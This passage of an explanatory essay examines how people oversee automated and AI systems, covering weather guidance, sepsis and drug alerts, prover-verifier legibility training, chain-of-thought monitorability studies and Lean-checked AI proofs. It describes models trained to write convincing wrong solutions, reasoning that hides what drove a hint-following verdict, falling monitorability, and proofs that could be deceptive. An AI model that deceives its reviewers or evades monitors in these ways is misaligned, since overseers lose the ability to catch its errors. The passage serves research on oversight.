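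Forecasters are also overseers of the AI models they use. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each about one of two prototypes. One prototype estimated the probability of severe hail, and the other the probability that a storm would take a particular form. The forecasters judged over time whether to trust a prototype, rather than deciding as soon as they saw it described. This suggests that a good explanation of a model cannot replace experience with it, and that forecasters may need to judge the model afresh when an update changes how it fails.

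In spring 2026, National Weather Service forecasters and researchers tested another way to explain uncertainty, according to CIRES (2026), an environmental research institute in Colorado. Ensemble sensitivity analysis takes an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and identifies which weather features are making the forecasts disagree. For example, six days before a winter storm in the north-eastern United States, the forecast was uncertain because the weather system responsible was still south of Alaska. Forecasters could expect a much more certain forecast about three days before the storm, when that system neared the West Coast.

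This lets an emergency manager act while the forecast is still uncertain. She can make cheap preparations now and schedule the expensive decision for the day when better information should arrive. In Grand Forks, people did not know that forecasters needed until mid-April to assess the blizzard, and they took the unchanged figure as a sign of confidence. The 2026 experiment was not specific to AI models, and its evidence is mostly that the forecasters who took part were enthusiastic. Nobody has yet shown that emergency managers make better decisions with these explanations.

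### Obeying a warning without understanding it

People can also respond correctly to a warning they do not understand. The clearest evidence comes from Google Chrome, whose developers can test warnings on very large numbers of people in ordinary use. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes one such project. Chrome shows an SSL warning when it cannot confirm that its connection to a website is private. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the cause may be harmless, such as a badly configured website or a wrong clock on the user's computer.

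Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the warning and heed it. They followed advice from warning research, rewriting the text in simpler words and describing the risk specifically. They also used what they call opinionated design, which makes the safe choice visually prominent. A bright button took people back to safety, and anyone who wanted to continue had to find a less obvious link first. They tested understanding with short surveys and behaviour with a field experiment.

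The share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Felt and colleagues attribute this change to the design and acknowledge that they failed to produce a warning people understood well. Google adopted the new warning anyway, which was reasonable because most people cannot find out whether an attacker is present, and someone who turns back unnecessarily usually loses only a visit to a website.

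An overseer is in a different position because her job includes catching wrong warnings. Suppose the water company put a large green "Replace pump" button on the engineer's screen and hid the option to wait in a menu. She would probably have replaced pump 7, and the company would have recorded an improvement. But she would also have replaced a pump in good condition whenever a faulty sensor raised the alarm. The company would notice this only if it scored correct and incorrect warnings separately. If she follows every recommendation, her review catches no errors, and the company could connect the system directly to the work orders.

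Prominent stop buttons are still useful in oversight. When a delay of seconds could be fatal, the safest default may be to stop the system first and investigate afterwards. The overseer then needs to understand the situation before deciding whether to restart it.

### A sepsis alert and the speed of response

Hospitals face the same problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics can save lives. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors patients' records with machine learning and alerts clinicians when it detects signs of sepsis. A clinician then evaluates the patient and confirms or dismisses the alert.

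*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports on the use of TREWS at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics, so these alerts were both correct and early enough to be useful.

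Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours to the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how their illness appeared, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Among patients the system also marked as high risk, the difference in death rates was 4.5 percentage points.

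Nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response, so the difference may not be due to speed alone. Clinicians might respond faster when sepsis is obvious, and patients with puzzling symptoms might die more often for other reasons. A well-staffed ward might both answer alerts sooner and give better care. Such differences would make prompt confirmation look more effective than it is. It could also look less effective than it is if clinicians hurried to the sickest patients. Statistical adjustment can correct only for what the records contain. A trial that introduced the alert on randomly chosen wards would measure the effect of having the system, and one that randomly varied how the alert appeared could show whether a better design speeds up the response.

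A companion study, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022), reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, an unusually high share, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. For patients with sepsis, confirmation within three hours was associated with a first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner. Clinicians who had already handled at least ten alerts were more likely to respond to a new one.

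The 38% figure also shows why obeying every alert would not have been enough. Clinicians did not confirm sepsis in most of the cases they evaluated. Some of them were surely wrong, but if they had obeyed every alert, they would have given antibiotics to many patients who did not need them. They could have learned from a positive predictive value how often alerts were right, but not whether a particular patient had sepsis. To judge that, they needed to see what had triggered the alert and compare it with what they knew about the patient.

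### Alert fatigue

Drug safety alerts appear when a doctor prescribes something that might interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed research on these alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. The habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many that do not matter is called alert fatigue.

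Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. If the checked overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts (0.526 × 0.47). A hospital that tried to reduce overrides without checking which were justified could push doctors to accept bad advice.

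Repetition appears to make fatigue worse. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied primary care clinicians. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in a visit. If that drop compounds, a clinician who sees four reminders is about a third as likely to accept each one as a clinician who sees a single reminder (0.7³ is about 0.34). Acceptance also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

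The benefit of an accurate alert depends partly on the other alerts around it. Clinicians may read a new alert carefully when a developer tests it by itself, but in practice it will compete with everything else on the screen. Vendors also have a reason to add alerts, since they may be blamed for a missed danger but rarely for clinicians' fatigue. The hospital therefore has to manage the total number of alerts. It can remove those that clinicians almost always override with good reason, show less urgent ones in a list, and reserve interruptions for cases that need an immediate decision. It should then check whether clinicians respond to more of the dangerous cases, since overrides could fall simply because there are fewer alerts.

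## Language model solutions and reasoning that are correct but hard to follow

A language model may give its overseer several pages of working and an answer, and she has to decide whether to rely on the answer. It can be correct even if she cannot follow the working. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a model's solution or reasoning and spot its errors. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI showed that training a model to be more accurate can make its solutions less legible.

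### Training for correct answers alone

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. The model had already learned from solutions written by people. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the rewarded kinds become more common. An automatic grader rewarded every solution with the right final answer and ignored the rest of the text.

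The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

Kirchner and colleagues measured the effect on readers by asking 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution, could not use calculators or scratch paper, and had to guess if they ran out of time. Half of the solutions were correct, and the study collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. They also took longer to reach a correct judgement. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably,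 where an overseer's check is most useful.

This study tested comprehension rather than asking people to rate clarity, but its scoring has a weakness. The paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but the instructions asked people to judge the whole solution. Someone who rejected a right answer because the steps made no sense was presumably marked wrong, so some of the errors may have been reasonable judgements. The ten-minute limit also probably gave people enough time to solve many of the problems themselves and ignore the model's working, which overseers can't do when a problem is too hard for them.

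### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues then looked for a way to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check as well as correct. Having people judge every solution during training would be slow and expensive, so they used a smaller language model as a stand-in for the human reader. They call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that scores them the verifier. They define checkability by two properties:

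- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a model of the same kind as the prover that someone has trained to write convincing mistakes.

A verifier could accept every correct solution by accepting everything, and it could be sound, meaning it never accepts an incorrect solution, by rejecting everything. To do both, it must be able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

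Kirchner and colleagues proved that the two properties are achievable exactly when a game between the models has an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. In this game, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes a prover that could produce any solution to any problem. No real model can do this, so the proof motivates the training method but does not guarantee that the method works. In practice, the researchers looked for approximate versions of both properties, and they could test soundness only against the attacks they thought to try.

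### Checkability training, round by round

The prover used about a thousand times as much computing power in its initial training as the verifier. A prompt told the prover to play one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky". The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for training each model. Each round of training then went as follows:

1. The researchers gathered solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
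2. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions with high scores. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions with high scores.
4. They added the new solutions, including the convincing mistakes, to the material for the next verifier.

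The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In an early example from OpenAI, it worked out that Shawna is 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. Two rounds later, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first uses the father's multiple instead of Shawna's, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

How well training worked depended on the exact reward. In the most successful version, Kirchner and colleagues compared the verifier's score for each solution with the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution that scored above average earned the difference if it fitted its role and lost the same amount if it did not. Any other solution lost one point, so even a correct solution in the helpful role was penalised if it was no more convincing than average. They also tried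 a reward that put the role first and convincingness second, but training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding any errors.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the original model, and many more of them were correct. The researchers had not trained on human judgements of clarity, and they were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check.

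The result depended on the size of the verifier. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They did not tune training separately for each size, so better settings might have prevented some of these failures.

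The researchers describe their pilot study with people as potentially flawed. Only ten people took part, with a minute for each solution, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The pilot is the source of the finding that people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, and of the human judgements of solutions from training with the largest verifier. The main finding about the helpful prover comes from the later study with 75 people, which mixed the rounds at random.

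### Whether the legibility tax is worth paying

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, and this loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

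Whether to accept this loss of accuracy depends on what happens after review. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 10% of the checkable model's solutions and 20% of the other model's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. These rates are in line with the near doubling of errors. The table shows the expected results for 100 problems.

| | Trained only for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
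| Right solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Right solutions the reviewer accepts | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong solutions the reviewer accepts | 4 | 4 |

The reviewer accepts the same number of wrong solutions from both models, but the less legible model produces ten more correct ones. On these assumptions, the gain in legibility does not justify losing those correct solutions for this task.

The answer changes if readers are especially bad at catching the less legible model's wrong solutions, which is plausible because their accuracy fell most on problems the model found hard. If the reviewer missed 40% of the wrong solutions, she would accept eight instead of four. The checkable model would then be the better choice if accepting a wrong solution did more than two and a half times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. A wrong drug dose could easily do that much harm, but a wrong homework answer might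 not.

Training for legibility may also reduce accuracy less than it appears to. The prover used the same text to work out the answer and to present it, so training it to write clearly may have interfered with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a second model to turn rough working into a readable justification.

### Training a translator instead

Kim and Lee tried this approach. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution. In its faithful role, it had to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. A small verifier learned to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and training alternated between the translator and the verifier as before.

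They also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept a solution whenever its answer is correct, but the model does not always have to be correct. This suits oversight better, because an overseer's job is to handle a system that is sometimes wrong.

Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
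| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Its solutions generally became shorter and better organised over the two rounds of training, and the verifier became harder to fool.

But Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so they showed that accuracy was preserved but not how much legibility improved. The 22.3% also comes from their own version of the earlier method, and the loss of about 35 percentage points is much larger than the 20 they attribute to the original experiment. They concede that the single model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which may explain part of the loss. A fairer comparison would let it work out the answer in a separate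 draft. The models were also small. The solver was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was released in 2023.

A tidy presentation could also make wrong answers more persuasive. At 56.9% accuracy, about 43 of every 100 translations argue for a wrong answer. The translator lost reward during training for making the solver's wrong answers unusually convincing, but in use the wrong answers aren't labeled. A trial with human readers should therefore compare the solver's original solutions, the translations, and the original solutions with only a cleaner layout, and report how often people accept wrong answers in each.

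If translations passed such a trial, more unreadable solutions would count as oversight failures, because the working test counts an accurate output as a failure only if a feasible form would have conveyed the information. A developer can now argue that making a model legible would reduce its accuracy too much. That argument would be much weaker if a translator could make the model's solutions readable afterwards.

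### Checking an answer without learning where it came from

A solution can be easy to check without showing how the model reached it. If a model outputs 8,633 = 89 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, but that does not show how the model found the factors. Conversely, a model might truthfully report that it chose an answer because the problem resembled one it had seen before. This would explain the answer but give the reader no way to check it.

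Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which describes the model's own reasoning. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

A translator that rewrites a solver's solution to make it easier to follow widens the gap between the reasoning people read and the reasoning that produced the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, even if the steps differ. If the solver reached the correct answer through two mistakes that cancelled out, a translation that replaced them with a correct argument would still count as faithful.

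For a mathematics problem, that replacement does no harm, because a valid argument establishes the answer wherever it came from. Formal proof checkers, which test every step of a proof mechanically, rely on the same principle. A forecast is different, because nobody can confirm it when it is made. Suppose the water company's system predicts that pump 7 will fail because a sensor reports heavy vibration, and a translator replaces this reasoning with a clear argument based on the pump's age. The engineer knows the sensor is broken, so she would have caught the error in the original reasoning, but the translation gives her no reason to doubt the forecast.

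An overseer who cannot fully check an answer therefore needs to know where it came from. The method is also limited in such cases because it requires training problems with known answers and works only where words can justify a conclusion. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in writing.

### How readable current models' reasoning is

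Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have other models read it, to understand what a model is doing. Since training often rewards only the final answer, this reasoning could become unreadable in the same way the school mathematics solutions did.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and reported that some already produced illegible reasoning. Three open models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote the final answer in clear prose. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones with the same kind of training.

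Jose also cut the reasoning off where it fell below a threshold of legibility and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy dropped by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable part helped the model answer correctly. The drop is hard to interpret, though, because cutting off readable reasoning halfway could also lower accuracy.

Part of the study did not replicate. Companies that host open models can set them up differently, and in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist suspected that a faulty setup had garbled R1's text. Nostalgebraist reran the test with Jose's code and the same 100 science questions, but used a different company's servers. R1's average illegibility score fell from about 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas about a fifth had scored 7 or more in the original data.

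The more readable version was also more accurate. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. Jose found this convincing and said that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its conclusions. But Jose added that unreadable reasoning might still help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more. Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, describes similar difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, although researchers have observed it in OpenAI's models.

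An organisation that tests legibility should run the test on the system its overseers will use, because the same model can produce readable text on one company's servers and gibberish on another's.

### Scores from a rating model

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, developed a test that takes few resources to run and that developers can repeat whenever they change a model. A language model reads the reasoning and scores its legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step that person would need to arrive at the answer.

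Legibility and coverage scores can differ. If a question in English asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a complete derivation in German gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility. The response "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it does not show where the 25 came from.

Emmons and colleagues tested the rating model by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Legibility scores fell when they encoded the text or replaced words with nonsense, and coverage scores fell when they removed important steps. They then scored five models on difficult questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, which supports nostalgebraist's conclusion that R1's reasoning is normally readable.

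These high scores show that the reasoning was mostly in plain, connected language, but not that an overseer could find a mistake in it. Emmons and colleagues scored only reasoning that led to correct answers, and a confused or mistaken argument can still get full marks for legibility. The rating model may also fill in a missing step that a person could not, and the researchers acknowledge that the rater's abilities determine which steps a model can leave out without losing marks. They also advise against using the scores as a training target, since a model could learn to score higher without becoming clearer.

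The five models date from 2025, and some newer ones appear harder to read. Developers publish system cards to report a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, describes the reasoning text of a related model, Mythos 5, as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

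Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. It can fall even if every sentence is clear, for example because the reasoning omits something. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the company's concerns come largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. An overseer cannot learn from either card how many more mistakes she would miss. To measure this, a developer would have to give people reasoning from the old and new models, with known errors in some of it, and compare how many errors they catch.

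### Whether a weaker reader can use the reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use stronger models' reasoning. They gave a weak model increasingly long portions of the reasoning, starting with the first few per cent, and asked it to finish the problem each time. The stronger model's "transfer utility" is the weak model's average accuracy across all portions. For example, if the weak model answers correctly 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the time after a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reasoning, the average is 52.5%. If its accuracy is instead 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, the average is 30%, because the useful part of the reasoning came in the last quarter.

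The study covered 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 4th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 10th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 11th |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd | 12th |
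| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th | 1st |

The most accurate model ranked second to last in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to be less useful to weaker ones, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-20B, the second most accurate at 76%, ranked only 9th in transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, third and fourth in accuracy, were among the most useful.

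Length had a stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.68. Long reasoning tends to include steps that a strong model could skip but a weak one needs. The extra length may not help people in the same way. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per problem, or roughly 4,000 words, while Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens. A small model can process 4,000 words in seconds, but a tired overseer may give up. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers and acknowledge that people's needs could differ.

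Finishing a problem is also different from finding a mistake in someone else's solution, so the researchers asked weak models to judge whether complete chains of thought had reached the right answer. Some chains contained an error that the researchers had inserted, and others were real failures. In mathematics, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning from models with high transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of flags that were correct was about 0.9 for both kinds of error, but it was calculated from at most a dozen models. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the weak models did not know enough science to check the facts, however clearly the reasoning stated them. A human overseer without the relevant training would have the same problem.

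Developers have little reason to expect legibility to improve on its own. Roytburg and colleagues also examined three reward models, which score outputs during training, and found that among correct answers the scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility. Training on those scores would therefore do little to favour reasoning that weaker readers can use.

### Readable steps and the steps that mattered

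Even clear reasoning may not show a reader which parts led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and should check again. Later, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checks. The first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

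Du and colleagues measured this by stopping the model after each step and letting it continue 50 times. They define the importance of a step as the change it makes:

importance of a step = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it

The second self-check therefore has an importance of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it raised or lowered the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one set of mathematics solutions from a small model, only 1.8% of steps met this standard.

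They then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. Models without special training did poorly. Models trained for the task did better, particularly when the final answer was wrong. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest were consequential, close to the maximum the noisy measurements allowed. In correct solutions, the figure was only 8% to 16%, compared with a maximum of about 72%. This may be partly because the models that solved the problems often settled on a wrong answer in the last step, which is easy to guess. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters and the judges at most 32 billion, and the study did not test human readers, so the results may not hold for much larger models or for people.

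In many cases, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. The researchers found that a small model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point from the first step onwards in 24% of its solutions in ordinary mode, and in 61% when it reasoned at length. Most of the benefit of the longer mode came from these solutions, and little came from discoveries partway through.

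A hint in the question could make the reasoning even less informative. Du and colleagues gave the same model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the question included a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. A reader could follow the moral argument in the other 85% without learning that it had barely affected the verdict. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that written reasoning makes models more accurate but does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them.

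A step can be essential to an argument and still have no measured importance. If a model would almost certainly have done a calculation correctly, writing it down does not change the chance of a correct answer, even though the answer depends on the calculation. An overseer who wants to verify the solution must still check that calculation. The measure is more useful when she wants to know why the model gave one answer rather than another, for example after an accident.

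Rerunning the model from different points gives better evidence for that purpose than looking for the paragraph that sounds decisive, but it takes a lot of compute. At 50 continuations per step, a chain of 300 steps needs 15,000 continuations. An investigator might run that many for one serious failure, but a company could not do so for every answer its overseers review.

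## Computer-checked proofs that people have yet to understand

The small language model that Kirchner and colleagues trained to check solutions became harder to fool, but nobody could show that it would catch every mistake, however clever. When mathematics is written as code, a program with fixed rules can check it instead. The program establishes whether a proof is correct, though people may still not understand it. In 2026, AI systems began to produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures, in some cases much faster than mathematicians could read them.

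### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The outcome of this check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday work, a blue double tick beside a theorem means the kernel has accepted it. The tick can appear even if the proof relies on an unfinished earlier result, so the next check lists every axiom behind the theorem. Three axioms are standard. If the list includes any others, the proof may assume something extra.

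The strictest check is for proofs that might be deceptive, which in the manual include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes that statement. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, it also confirms that all the definitions used in the statement match in both files, which stops a prover from replacing a hard theorem with an easy one.

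Even this check assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the software has no relevant bugs and that the trusted statement is right. Lean can establish that a theorem has a valid proof, but according to the manual, people have to judge for themselves whether the theorem's statement means what they intended.

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, `d ∣ p` means that d divides p. The writer intends to define a prime as a number greater than 1 that no number between 1 and itself divides, but puts the two letters the wrong way round:

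```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ (p ∣ d)

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : 2 < n) (even : 2 ∣ n) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
```

Under this definition, p is prime if it does not divide any number between 1 and p. No number divides a smaller positive number, so every number above 1 qualifies, including 4 and 98. The theorem is then trivial, because 2 and n − 2 always work. For n = 100, the "primes" are 2 and 98. Lean would accept the proof with only its standard axioms, and comparator would accept it too if the trusted file contained the same mistake. The error is easy to catch by testing the definition on known cases, for example by trying to prove that 9 is not prime.

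### A counterexample that fits in a few lines

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant shows whether the map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. It turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

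```
u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Anyone can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. The determinant is −2 everywhere, though this takes longer to work out by hand.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the result in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. It reports that a Lean verification appeared on the day of the announcement. Several mathematicians also verified the result independently, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The result is short enough that formal verification added little to what people could check for themselves.

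Checking the map did not explain why it worked. The determinant could have had more than a thousand non-constant terms, and all of them cancel. A day later, the mathematician Terence Tao gave a geometric explanation in the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

The explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can be split into these factors in three ways, because any of the roots can belong to the linear factor, so the multiplication can't be reversed overall. But if the two factors share no root, someone who knows the product and roughly what the factors were can tell which roots belong to which factor. With the factors suitably scaled, the multiplication can therefore be reversed locally.

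This setting has too many dimensions, so the last step is to take a slice of it that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could show by calculation that a suitable slice exists, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does. The lack of such an explanation doesn't affect whether the conjecture is false.

### A proof that experts took longer to read

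The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how many times a computer must read its input to answer a yes-or-no question. After a quantum computer has read its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input's bits. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the probability barely depended on the remaining bits. On most inputs, it would need at most polynomially more reads than the quantum computer, so the quantum computer could not have an exponential advantage on those inputs.

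The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the full proof, sent comments and began a shorter exposition for other experts. It was available by 8 November, so they probably took less than three months to understand and explain the proof.

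In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it. The expert review would have been weaker evidence without the certificate. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an attempted solution that later turned out to be fallacious.

### A certified proof that specialists have only begun to read

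Two smooth spaces can match continuously without matching smoothly. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

The Lean proof establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof takes a different route from the lead paper and leaves out some of the papers' further results, including the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. Someone who saw only the label "verified in Lean" on the release could easily think it covered all six papers.

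The lead paper uses a method that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, wrote that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invited others to help write one. Morrison was partly joking, but was unusually well placed to judge the argument by reading it. On 5 December, specialists were only starting to examine the papers.

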